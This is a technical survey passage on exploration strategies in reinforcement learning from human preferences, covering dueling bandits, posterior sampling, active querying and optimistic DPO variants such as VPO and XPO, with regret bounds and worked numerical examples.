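In real projects, votes come from many annotators, and sometimes from other models, whose standards differ. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume that M sources vote in every round between the learner's trajectory and one from a fixed reference policy. Each source may deviate from the ideal win probabilities, but by at most ω in total over all T rounds.

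Their algorithm gives less weight to votes on pairs for which its estimates are still very uncertain, where a biased vote can do the most damage. Its preference regret against the reference policy is of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the problem, and no algorithm can guarantee a better dependence on T, M and ω. A standard optimistic algorithm that pools all votes as if they were unbiased can have regret of order ω√T. With 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and ω = 10, the two formulas give 60 and 1,000.

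Adding annotators reduces the effect of chance but not of a bias they share. The guarantee is also weaker for steady disagreements than these figures suggest. If every annotator slightly favours long answers, shifting each win probability by one percentage point, then after a million rounds ω is 10,000, while √(T/M) with 4 sources is only 500. Regret then grows in proportion to T, and in the worst case no algorithm can prevent this.

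### When one label per trajectory is enough

A learner with a fixed data set can't design new pairs to find out which steps mattered. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how much such a learner loses when each trajectory has a single label. They first consider labels that are noisy scores of the total reward. Their pessimistic algorithm fits a reward for each step to these scores and needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy. The coverage term C is the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state-action pair more often than the data do.

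No algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, while the lower bound with a reward label for every step is H³/ε². For ten-step episodes, using a single label makes the bound about 10 times larger. The hard examples have good coverage and no random transitions, so the increase comes entirely from the labels. Intuitively, a single label is noisier because the variance of one score between 0 and H can be of order H², whereas H separate scores between 0 and 1 with independent noise have a total variance of order H.

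Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on H and C with Bradley–Terry votes on pairs of trajectories, multiplied by a factor that depends on the comparison model. They treat this factor as a constant, but the slope of σ at a gap of H shrinks like e^(−H), so the factor may matter more than H⁴ for long episodes.

These results rely on the total reward being a sum over steps, so that each step contributes to the label regardless of the others. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, if a trajectory succeeds only when every step is right, as in a proof where one wrong line invalidates the whole. In their example, getting the average shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps. Almost every trajectory in the data is a failure, and its label doesn't show whether one step was wrong or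 all of them.

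## The case for sampling from uncertainty and choosing informative questions

The confidence sets in optimistic algorithms are often far too wide, and searching for the most uncertain pair of policies usually takes too long. Many researchers therefore prefer a learner that keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and samples from it at random, so that it tries each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. Others prefer a learner that asks the question it expects to learn the most from.

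### Two draws from the posterior

The learner starts with a prior, a distribution that describes its beliefs about the rewards before any votes. Combining the prior with the votes gives the posterior. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one reward function from the posterior and acts as if it were true. With comparisons, a round has four steps:

1. The learner draws two reward functions independently from the posterior.
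2. It finds the best option under each.
3. It shows these two options, and a person picks one.
4. It updates the posterior with the vote.

Suppose two kettle answers remain, and the posterior for B's reward minus A's is normal with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. B has the higher reward in 16% of draws, so the two draws in a round have different winners 27% of the time. In most other rounds A wins both draws, and the vote provides no information. If 50 more comparisons of A with B leave the mean unchanged, the standard deviation falls to 0.25 and the draws have different winners in under 5% of rounds. Exploration therefore decreases as the learner becomes more certain, without an exploration bonus.

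*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) gave the first regret bound for a method of this kind. Its algorithm handles a fixed list of K options and doesn't assume a hidden reward. It draws a win probability for every pair and picks the option that beats the most others in this draw. Then it draws again and picks the challenger with the highest sampled chance of beating the first option. The first option's chance against itself is fixed at ½, so it becomes its own challenger when no other option's sampled chance is higher.

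Sampling alone can lead the learner to keep picking the wrong option here. In an example from Wu and Liu, one option beats every rival 50.1% of the time, while a second loses narrowly to the first but beats all the others every time. The second option will usually beat more rivals in the sampled probabilities, so the learner keeps picking it. The algorithm therefore uses confidence bounds to drop options that are unlikely to be the winner. The Bradley–Terry model rules out this example, because an option that narrowly beats the second would also beat the others nearly every time.

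With K options and T rounds, regret is at most of order K² log T. The bound improves to K log T + K² log log T if one option beats all others and a mild condition on ties holds. For ten options and a million rounds, the two bounds are about 1,380 and 400, ignoring constants. Wu and Liu measure regret by the share of rivals an option beats, so a narrow defeat counts as much as a heavy one.

### Putting some optimism back

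For linear rewards with d features, the learner can draw two lists of weights instead of a probability for every pair. But plain Thompson sampling may not choose optimistic models often enough, a weakness that *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identified for numerical rewards. If early bad luck makes the best option look poor, the learner rarely draws models that favour it, and so rarely collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

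Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapted the remedy to comparisons. They draw weights θ with probability proportional to

prior(θ) · likelihood(θ)^η · exp(μ · G(θ)),

where η and μ are settings. G(θ) adds up, over past rounds, how far the best available answer would have beaten the answer chosen by the other draw if θ were true. Suppose two lists of weights fit the votes equally well, but over ten rounds the average lead is 2 under one and 0.5 under the other. With μ = 0.1, the first becomes e^1.5, or 4.5, times as likely to be drawn relative to the second.

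The average dueling regret, measured in reward, is of order d√T, ignoring logarithms, as for Maximum-Informative-Pair. Choosing the answers is easier, because the learner finds the best answer for each draw separately instead of searching over pairs. The proof also relies on the two answers being independent given the past votes. But the learner has to sample from a complicated distribution. Li and colleagues suggest doing this with Langevin Monte Carlo, which repeatedly moves the weights towards more probable values and adds random noise. In their simulations, the algorithm had much lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair and CoLSTIM. These results aren't conclusive evidence against optimism, because the feel-good term is itself a form of optimism.

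### Sampling whole policies

Dueling posterior sampling, by Novoseller and colleagues, extends the two draws to sequences of actions. Each draw contains a reward for every step and a set of transition probabilities. The learner computes the best policy for each draw and runs both policies, and a person then chooses the better trajectory.

The guarantee concerns Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over problems drawn from the prior. A learner with low Bayesian regret can still do badly on a problem that the prior treats as rare. The proof uses the information ratio Γ, a number for which

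(expected loss in a round)² ≤ Γ × (information gained in that round about the best policy).

The total information can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the best policy, measured by its entropy E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total expected loss over N rounds is then at most √(Γ·E·N). This proof uses the limit on information where the optimistic proof uses the limit on squared widths.

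With S states and A actions, Γ is eventually at most SA/2, and E is at most S log A times the number of steps per episode. Adding the losses of both policies gives S√(2AT log A), where T counts individual steps. The proof assumes that the win margin is proportional to the reward gap, so it doesn't cover Bradley–Terry. In simulations, the algorithm also worked with Bradley–Terry votes. On one task, a small reward nearby distracts from a larger one further away. There, the algorithm mostly did better with moderately noisy votes than with nearly noiseless ones, because the nearly noiseless votes made it harder to leave the small reward.

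Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, wanted an algorithm that runs in reasonable time and has a guarantee for every problem, not just on average. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise, more of it in directions that the comparisons have measured poorly. It also adds noise to its estimates of future reward. As with PROSTO's random bonus, ordinary planning methods still work.

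The learner compares its newest policy with the previous one. Christiano and colleagues drew both clips from the same policy, so the two can be nearly identical once the policy becomes predictable. The previous policy usually differs a little from the newest one and, unlike a fixed opponent, improves along with the learner. Since each policy appears in two rounds, total regret is about twice the regret of the newest policies alone.

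Wu and Sun describe their algorithm as the first for preference feedback with both a polynomial running time and worst-case regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T. The bound is very large. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as H^(11/2)·d^(17/2)·√T for episodes of H steps, ignoring logarithms. With H = 5, d = 10 and step rewards between 0 and 1, the two policies together can lose at most 10 per episode, and the bound exceeds the largest possible total loss until about 5 × 10^22 episodes. The result shows that efficient learning is possible in principle, but the bound is too loose to help estimate how many comparisons a real project needs.

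### Paying for information

Thompson sampling never shows an option that can't be the best, even when a vote on it would be very informative. Suppose exactly one of 64 descaling recipes works. An answer's reward is 6 if it contains that recipe and 0 otherwise, minus 1 if it lists several recipes, because that makes it long. The best answer is always the working recipe alone, so Thompson sampling compares only single recipes, and a typical vote rules out only the loser. A vote between two lists of 32 shows which half contains the working recipe. Six votes that each halve the candidates will almost always find it.

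*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) proposes a rule that can take advantage of informative questions when rewards are numerical. The rule minimizes the squared expected loss divided by the mutual information gained about the best action, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about that action from an observation.

For preferences over trajectories, Qi and colleagues use a sum instead of a ratio. Their learner picks the policy that maximizes

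expected reward + (λ/2) × information gained,

where λ sets the value of information. It compares this policy with a fixed baseline, whose losses don't count towards regret. Learning every detail of a large environment would be wasteful, so the theory divides the possible environments into M groups. Within a group, the policy that is best for one environment earns nearly the same in the others, and the learner only has to find the right group.

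Bayesian regret is then of order H^(3/2)·√(T log M), or H²√(SAT) with S states and A actions, ignoring logarithms. The proof uses the fact that the chosen policy scores at least as well on the sum as Thompson sampling's policy would, then bounds Thompson sampling's information ratio. The same steps give Thompson sampling the same bound, so the theorem doesn't show that favoring informative policies helps.

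Another weakness of the proof is that the information it adds up includes the hidden reward of each step, which the learner never sees. If every vote were a coin toss, these rewards would still count as new information in every round, and the total would eventually exceed log M, the proof's stated limit. Qi and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the posterior converges to the truth, and they say this assumption is why their bound has no factor κ. But convergence can be slow when most votes are nearly certain, and the bound contains a constant of unspecified size for the early rounds. The bound therefore gives little reason to think a large reward range is harmless.

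The groups take a lot of computation to find, so Qi and colleagues also offer an approximation with a regret bound of the same order. It adds a bonus to each step's reward based on how much the plausible environments differ at that step, then runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This version is practical, but it does not account for the information in the human's vote when it chooses a policy, and it closely resembles an exploration bonus.

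### When only the final policy counts

A company that tests a chatbot privately may not care how bad the test answers are. It wants low simple regret, which is the shortfall of the one policy it releases. Cumulative regret adds up the losses from every round, so it suits a chatbot that learns while serving customers. A learner with cumulative regret of √T over T rounds can release one of its past policies at random and have expected simple regret of 1/√T. Low simple regret doesn't guarantee low cumulative regret, because a learner can find an excellent policy after trying thousands of terrible ones.

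*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses posterior sampling for this purpose. Its algorithm, PSPL, turns an existing set of comparisons into a prior. In each new episode, it draws two models, runs the best policy for each, and collects a preference between the two resulting trajectories. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable model.

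For a fixed amount of earlier data, simple regret after T episodes is of order √(S²AH³/T), ignoring logarithms. With 20 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, reducing simple regret to 0.1 takes about 20 million episodes by this formula. The full bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of earlier comparisons, regardless of the number of states. This is hard to believe for large problems, because a hundred comparisons carry at most 100 bits, far too few to identify the best of four actions in each of 1,000 states.

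The posterior rarely has a simple form, so instead of drawing from it, the practical version of PSPL makes a new fit to randomly altered data each time. It keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and also perturbs the prior. On two simulated control tasks, this version had lower simple regret than dueling posterior sampling and the optimistic algorithm from *Dueling RL*. However, the optimistic algorithm didn't receive the earlier comparisons, so its test against PSPL wasn't fair.

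### Asking for fewer labels

Regret is summed over rounds, but a chatbot can answer millions of questions without asking anyone to compare its answers. When labels are the main expense, the learner also has to decide whether to ask for a comparison. Wu and Sun draw pairs of reward functions from their noise distribution. Each function predicts the gap in reward between the two trajectories, and the learner asks for a comparison only if the predictions within a pair differ enough on average.

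*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) shows how few labels can be enough when rewards are linear and the best answer to every prompt has a reward at least Δ higher than the others. In each round, the algorithm draws one answer at random and finds the answer with the largest optimistic estimate of its reward advantage over the first. If the pair's width, which measures uncertainty about their reward difference, is below a threshold of about Δ/√d, where d is the feature dimension, the algorithm shows both answers without asking for a vote. Otherwise, it redraws the first answer from its current policy, asks for a vote and updates.

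The limit on labels follows from the optimistic proof, in which the squared widths add up to about d, ignoring logarithms. If every labelled pair has a squared width of at least Δ²/d, the number of labels is at most about d²/Δ². In unlabelled rounds, the remaining error is too small to hide a lead of Δ, so the first answer is the best one. Only labelled rounds add regret, and the usual bound for n of them is d√n. Setting n to d²/Δ² gives a regret bound of about d²/Δ, so the bounds on labels and regret do not grow with T.

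Ignoring constants and κ, d = 10 and Δ = 0.5 give 400 labels and a regret of 200. Lowering Δ to 0.1 raises these to 10,000 labels and a regret of 1,000. The algorithm needs to know Δ in advance, and a single prompt with two nearly equal top answers makes Δ tiny. The regret also leaves out the second answer, which is random in every round. Ji and colleagues justify this by arguing that users only take the answer they prefer.

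One version of DPO collects human labels only for pairs on which the language model is uncertain, and trains on the model's own predictions for the rest. It matched ordinary DPO with about half the human labels.

### Near-ties or wide intervals

Often the pairs already exist, and the learner only chooses which ones people will compare. Active preference optimization (Das et al., 2025) picks the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026) report in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that guarantees for methods of this type are typically of order d/√T after T labels, and that these are worst-case guarantees that do not improve when the problem is easier.

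Zhao and Jun object that a wide interval may not matter. If a gap lies somewhere between 1 and 5, the winner is already clear. Their goal is to predict the better answer correctly for every pair in the pool, so they divide the labels among pairs to minimize the largest value of

(standard error of a pair's gap)² / (true gap)².

This favours near-ties, where identifying the winner requires the smallest estimation errors. Since the true gaps are unknown, the algorithm works in stages and drops pairs once their winner is clear. It then asks for votes on all the selected pairs again, because its confidence bound doesn't hold for pairs chosen based on earlier votes. The main term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. The constant depends on the largest gap and is about 19 for gaps of up to 5.

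A simpler version asks about the pair for which

half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|

is largest. Suppose there are d pairs, each with its own feature, and all have a gap of 1 except one with a gap of ε. A rule that looks only at width keeps measuring every pair equally well until it resolves the near-tie, which takes about d/ε² labels. The simpler version of Zhao and Jun takes about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

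The two rules disagree about the following pairs, whose gaps have normal posteriors. The last two rows give mutual information in thousandths of a nat (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap | 3 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.2 |
| 95% interval | 1 to 5 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Chance that the trailing answer is better | 0.1% | 31% |
| Information from one vote about the size of the gap | 29 | 5 |
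| Information from one vote about which answer is better | 1.2 | 2.9 |

A rule based on width picks pair 1, and the near-tie rule picks pair 2. Plausible rewards can disagree about the size of the gap or about which option wins, so a rule to ask where they disagree most is ambiguous. Two draws from the posterior differ by 1.13 on average in the gap for pair 1 and by only 0.23 for pair 2. But they imply different winners in 0.3% of cases for pair 1 and 43% for pair 2.

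The better choice depends on what the rewards are for. If the chatbot only has to pick one answer from each pair, pair 2 matters far more, because picking the current leader loses 0.04 on average, compared with 0.0004 for pair 1. If developers will use the rewards to train a policy with a KL penalty, the size of a gap matters too, because it determines how much probability each answer gets. A vote on pair 1 may also measure a feature that decides the winner in many other pairs.

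Near-ties can also waste labels. If the true gap in pair 2 is 0.1, it takes about 1,500 more votes to bring the standard deviation down to 0.05, where the interval barely excludes zero. Those votes prevent a loss of at most 0.1 each time the chatbot answers. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair as an equal mistake, but if the goal is low regret in reward, the learner can leave such a pair unresolved and use its labels elsewhere.

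## Optimistic objectives for training language models

Optimistic algorithms for linear bandits summarize past comparisons in a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features, and use it to build an ellipsoid of plausible rewards. This is infeasible for a whole language model. If each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model counted as a feature, the matrix would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries and fill about 256 million terabytes. The ellipsoid would also be unreliable, because a neural network's rewards aren't linear in its parameters. The learner would still have to search all possible texts for the most promising answer.

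In May 2024, three groups independently published methods that avoid keeping a set of plausible rewards: value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), exploratory preference optimization (XPO) and self-exploring language models (SELM). These methods favour a reward that fits the preference data and under which a high value is achievable, an idea that Kumar and Becker used for control problems in 1982. For a language model, this adds only one term to the DPO loss.

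### Deriving the extra term

For a candidate reward r, let J*(r) be the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that any policy can reach. The derivation of π_β showed that this is β·E[log Z(x)]. An optimistic learner picks the reward that maximizes

ℓ(r) + α·J*(r),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons and α sets the degree of optimism.

This objective has no maximum yet, because adding any positive constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged and raises J* by that constant. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) therefore fixes the level of the rewards by choosing a calibration policy, π_cal, and requiring its average reward to be zero. J*(r) is then the difference between the best policy's average reward and that of π_cal, minus the KL penalty.

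The policy π that is best for r satisfies r(x, a) = β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x). Averaging both sides over answers from π_cal makes the left side zero, so

J*(r) = −β·E_cal[log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))].

The π_ref part doesn't depend on the policy, so we can drop it. Training then consists of minimizing

L_DPO(π) + αβ·E_cal[log π(a|x)],

where L_DPO is the ordinary DPO loss, summed over the comparisons. The last term is new, and reversing its sign gives the pessimistic version of VPO for fixed data.

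Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object that the bonus has no effect under a KL penalty. They write each reward as β log(π/π_ref), which makes Z(x) = 1 and J* = 0 for every candidate, so optimistic training is the same as plain DPO. The algebra is correct but leaves out the calibration, so it doesn't refute VPO's theory. It does show that the whole bonus comes from the comparison with π_cal. SELM makes this comparison explicit by subtracting the average reward of the reference policy's answers, which gives the same extra term with π_cal = π_ref.

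### Where the probability goes

Minimizing the new term lowers the probability of answers from the calibration policy, π_cal. In DPO, a policy's probabilities also express its estimated rewards. The best policy can have a much higher estimated reward than π_cal only if typical answers from π_cal have low estimated rewards, and answers with low estimated rewards become less probable. The probability they lose moves to other answers, which people then compare.

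Suppose the reference policy gives kettle answers A and B 45% of the time each and a citric acid recipe 10% of the time. Thousands of votes show that A and B are equally good, but nobody has compared the recipe with either. Let the recipe's reward be c above theirs, with β = 1 and π_cal = π_ref. The bonus is then J* = log(0.9 + 0.1e^c) − 0.1c:

| c | Bonus J* | Probability of the recipe |
|---|---|---|
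| −5 | 0.40 | 0.07% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.26 | 94% |

All three values of c fit the votes equally well, so plain DPO's objective doesn't favor moving the recipe from 10%. If c must lie between −5 and 5, the optimistic learner picks 5 and gives the recipe 94% of the time. New votes will soon show whether the recipe is good enough to justify that rate.

The extra term can also lengthen responses. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and the last one marks the end of the text. Halving any token's probability, including the end marker's, lowers the sum by 0.69. If training lowers the end marker's probability, the model more often keeps writing where a calibration answer stops. Training need not do this, however, and the lengths that Mei and colleagues report show no clear trend. Over three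 rounds, answers averaged 1,638, 1,663 and 1,713 characters with VPO, compared with 1,598, 1,717 and 1,717 with DPO.

### Who supplies the second answer

In online DPO, both answers in a comparison usually come from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail badly when β is small. Their example has only two answers, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Both samples are then nearly always the worse answer, and comparing identical answers provides no information. For β = 0.01, there is a fixed chance that every policy in the first 134,000 rounds stays at least 1/8 below the best value.

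VPO also takes both answers from the current policy but adds the bonus. Mei and colleagues assume linear rewards with d features and values between −C and C. They prove that KL-regularized regret is at most of order

e^(2C + C/β)·√(M·d·T),

ignoring logarithms, where M is the largest ratio between the probabilities that π_cal and π_ref give to the same answer. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000.

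The e^(2C) part comes from the slope of the link function, and the e^(C/β) part comes from the choice of pairs. The proof needs the reward gap between the policy's answers and the calibration answers, but people only compare the policy's answers with one another. The current policy may give an answer up to e^(2C/β) times less often than the reference policy does, so the proof multiplies the squared error by e^(2C/β), which multiplies the error itself by e^(C/β).

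XPO avoids this problem by drawing one answer from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, so the votes measure the gap used in the proof. Its extra term is α times the sum of log π over all the reference answers shown so far, which requires no additional sampling. The second answer can also come from another fixed policy or from a random past policy. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both answers from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β even when the reference policy has good coverage. But as with the fixed trajectory τ₀, comparisons with a fixed policy become less informative as the learner improves.

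| Method | Answers that the extra term makes less likely | Model of a response | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | those of a fixed calibration policy | a single action | √T regret for linear rewards, with a factor e^(C/β) |
| XPO | those of the reference policy or another chosen sampler | a sequence of tokens | √T regret for general policy classes, without a factor exponential in 1/β |
| SELM | those of the reference policy | a single action | none |

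### DPO as a way to reduce Bellman errors

XPO's theory treats a response as a Markov decision process. The state s_h is the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action a_h is the next token. Let Q(s, a) be an estimate of the value of writing token a in state s, including the rest of the response and its KL penalty. Any policy with the same possible tokens as π_ref can be written as

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·e^((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β),

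where V(s) is the value of the state and makes the probabilities add up to one. For consistent estimates, Q equals the token's reward plus the value of the next state. The difference is called the Bellman error:

e_h = Q(s_h, a_h) − r(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1}).

Now add up β log(π/π_ref) over the tokens of a response τ. All the state values cancel except the first, which leaves

β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) = r(τ) − V(s_1) + e_1 + … + e_H.

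The left side is the implicit reward that DPO assigns to the response. Two responses to the same prompt share V(s_1), so the gap between their implicit rewards is the true reward gap plus the difference in their total Bellman errors. Fitting the votes therefore shrinks the differences in Bellman errors, although DPO never computes Q or V. The optimal policy π_β has no Bellman errors, so its implicit reward for every response is the true reward minus a constant.

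The cancellation works only in a deterministic environment, where the state and the action determine the next state. This is true within a single response, where each new state just adds the chosen token, but not in a conversation with a real user. Suppose a chatbot sends the same message to two users. One thanks it, for a reward of 1, and the other leaves, for a reward of 0. The chatbot's probabilities are identical in both conversations, so the implied rewards are equal although the true rewards differ. Xie and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective doesn't suit random environments without changes.

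### XPO's guarantee and the coverage coefficient

The proof for XPO starts from an exact formula for a policy's shortfall, J(π_β) − J(π), which is the sum of

- β·E_ref[log π(τ) − log π_β(τ)], and
- the average amount by which π's implied rewards overstate its lead over the reference policy.

The bonus reduces the first part. The second part is large only if the policy mispredicts the rewards of its own responses. People then compare those responses next, and their votes correct the error. Since π_β predicts every reward gap exactly, it remains a strong candidate. The policy that training selects must therefore do at least as well as π_β on fit and optimism combined, apart from noise in the votes.

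The number of such corrections depends on the coverage coefficient of the policy class Π:

C_cov is the smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(τ)/μ(τ) across all responses τ and policies π in Π.

If C_cov is 10, some distribution μ gives every response at least a tenth of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. μ can be far from the reference policy. For example, there may be two answers, with the reference policy giving the better one 0.1% of the time. The reference policy's coverage ratio can then reach 1,000, but C_cov is at most 2, because μ can give each answer half the time.

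With a suitable α, the best of XPO's policies after T rounds falls short of π_β by at most about

(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log|Π| / T),

where V_max limits the size of the implied rewards, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and the formula leaves out factors of log T. The class must contain π_β. Because nothing here grows exponentially in 1/β, developers can let β shrink as T grows and obtain a guarantee for ordinary reward. The factor e^(2R_max) remains, and Chen and colleagues designed a later algorithm, SE-POPO, to remove it.

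Nobody knows C_cov for a real language model, and it can be very large. In the earlier example with one good answer among a million, it is about a million if the class has a policy for each answer that could be the good one. The guarantee is an improvement over relying on the reference policy, but a rare answer that resembles no other can still be hard to find.

### What the code approximates

Li and colleagues trained language models with all three methods. Code for such training departs from the theory in several places:

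| Step | In the proof | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Next policy | the best one in the whole class | gradient steps from an earlier policy |
| Weight α | a formula with constants that nobody knows, such as C_cov | a value that developers tune |
| Calibration answers in VPO | samples from a fixed policy with average reward zero | answers that lost their comparisons |
| Schedule | many rounds with new votes | about three rounds with large batches |
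| Votes | Bradley–Terry choices | choices by another AI model |

The large batches are the least worrying, because the theories for VPO and XPO also allow batches. Using rejected answers as VPO's calibration answers matters more because, as Li and colleagues point out, rejected answers don't have the average reward of zero that the derivation requires. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected answers, so the extra term mostly strengthens that effect.

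Finding the next policy is difficult because the bonus makes the objective non-convex. In the citric acid example, training starts at c = 0, where the bonus is lowest and its slope is zero. Gradient steps would never leave that point with exact averages, but with sampled answers they move in a direction that depends on chance. If the recipe makes up more than 10% of the calibration sample, the first step lowers its probability, and later steps can push it towards 0.07% instead of 94%. The proofs assume that training finds the higher peak. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to become harder as β approaches zero, which is also where their guarantee is most useful.

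### Penalties other than KL

Some developers replace the KL penalty, partly because policies trained with it can still exploit errors in the reward model. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over answers from the reference policy, where u = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u log u. Repeating the derivation with a general f gives

J*(r) = −β·E_cal[f′(u)] + β·E_ref[u·f′(u) − f(u)].

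Under KL, the second average is always 1, so only one term matters. With other divergences, the second average depends on the policy. For the forward KL divergence, f(u) = −log u, it equals E_ref[log u] − 1. This is highest when the policy matches the reference policy, so this part of the bonus discourages exploration. Li and colleagues prove the same for a broad family of divergences.

The general exploratory bonus depends directly on the policy's probabilities. Its defining condition is that it must push the policy more strongly towards an answer the less often earlier policies gave that answer. In practice, the reference policy replaces the earlier ones. The loss terms in XPO and SELM also satisfy this condition. However, the condition doesn't take people's votes into account, and a rare answer isn't necessarily an uncertain one, since people may already have compared it many times and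 found it bad.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty from the comparisons themselves. Its algorithm adds an explicit bonus to the fitted reward, based on the same measure of surprise as the eluder dimension. It draws one answer from the current policy and the other from the previous policy. For every divergence the paper covers, regret is measured against the best policy for that divergence and is of order log T. It grows this slowly because a small reward error moves the policy only slightly from the peak of its objective, so the loss is proportional to the square of the error. For linear rewards, the squared widths add up to about d log T, and the step that produced √T in the bandit proof is unnecessary.

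The theorem requires f′ to have no finite value at zero, which rules out the pure chi-squared penalty but allows a mixture of chi-squared and KL. The constant in the bound is smaller for this mixture than for KL, and at least as large for forward KL as for KL. This doesn't show that the mixture produces better answers, because regret is measured against a different target for each penalty. Computing the bonus requires searching through the candidate rewards in every round. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated problems with ten answers and 25 features, where they could use a simple formula instead.

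### Bonuses built from past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the ellipsoid again, but in a much smaller space. Their method, DEPO, averages the last-layer activations of a frozen language model over the tokens of an answer, then uses a fixed random projection to compress the result into d numbers, which serve as the answer's features. The width of a pair then has the same formula as in a linear bandit, and updating the inverse matrix after a comparison takes only about d² operations.

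In theory, DEPO adds to the DPO objective the average of

σ(implied reward gap + b),

where b is a multiple of the pair's width. The average runs over one answer from the current policy and one from a sampling policy, which is an earlier copy that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. The policy can raise this average by giving more answers that the comparisons have covered poorly. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on preference regret that improves when the comparisons cover the features well. They assume that every round's pairs vary in all feature directions by some minimum amount on average, which is much of what exploration is supposed to achieve.

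The code departs substantially from the theory by computing the bonus on past pairs, because generating new answers for every update would take too long. The widths of those pairs don't depend on the policy, so b can only change how strongly each old pair affects training, through the slope of σ. If the implied gap is −3, raising b from 0 to 3 raises the slope from 0.045 to 0.25. If the gap is 0, the same change lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.045. The bonus therefore helps answers whose probability the policy has already lowered on little evidence, which is one of DEPO's aims, but it doesn't directly reward unseen answers. The published training formula also departs from the theory by raising the probability of the sampling policy's answer, whereas the theoretical bonus lowers it. This difference may be a misprint.

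The other change is to the size of the bonus b. In theory, its multiplier depends on the slope of the link function and grows slowly, so b shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The code instead divides by the median width of past pairs, so a typical b stays about the same size throughout training, even as the learner becomes more certain. Poorly covered pairs still get a larger b than well-covered ones.

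## The case for greedy sampling without an exploration bonus

Exploration bonuses are difficult to compute for a language model, and the code that implements them often departs from the theory. Online DPO and its relatives omit them and sample greedily. The learner fits a reward to the votes so far, trains the policy on that reward with the KL penalty, and collects the next comparisons from the trained policy. Defenders of greedy sampling argue that the KL penalty already provides exploration, because it keeps the policy from ever settling on a single answer.

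"Greedy" means here that the learner takes its reward estimate at face value. It still chooses its answers at random. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, each round has three steps:

1. The learner draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a person picks the better one.
2. It fits a reward r̂ to all the votes so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Its next policy is the exact solution for that reward, π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·e^(η·r̂(x,a)) / Z(x), with η = 1/β.

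Kang changes the first step and draws both answers from the current policy.

### Every answer stays in play

Suppose every fitted reward lies between −B and B. The factor e^(η·r̂) then lies between e^(−ηB) and e^(ηB). Z(x) is the average of this factor over the reference policy's answers, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−2ηB) ≤ π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ e^(2ηB).

Shifting rewards from [0, 1] to [−½, ½] gives B = ½, so the ratio stays between e^(−η) and e^η. Every answer that the reference policy can give therefore keeps a positive probability, no matter how many of its first comparisons it loses.

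In the dueling bandit with five stock answers, a learner without optimism could permanently stop choosing the best answer after four unlucky votes. Now suppose the reference policy gives each answer 20% of the time, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η = 1. The worst possible fit assigns the best answer a reward of 0 and the others a reward of 1. Even then, the learner gives the best answer 8.4% of the time, about once in 12 questions, and the new votes soon correct the fit.

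### Small errors cost very little

The KL-regularized loss in a round is β times the KL divergence from the current policy to the target π_β. To see how it depends on the error in the fitted reward, write Δ = r̂ − r and let π_s be the solution for the reward r + sΔ. As s goes from 0 to 1, π_s moves from π_β to the current policy. Let Z_s be its normalizing constant. The first derivative of log Z_s with respect to s is η times the average of Δ under π_s, and the second is η² times its variance. Integrating by parts then gives

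J(π_β) − J(π) = η ∫ s·Var_s(Δ) ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

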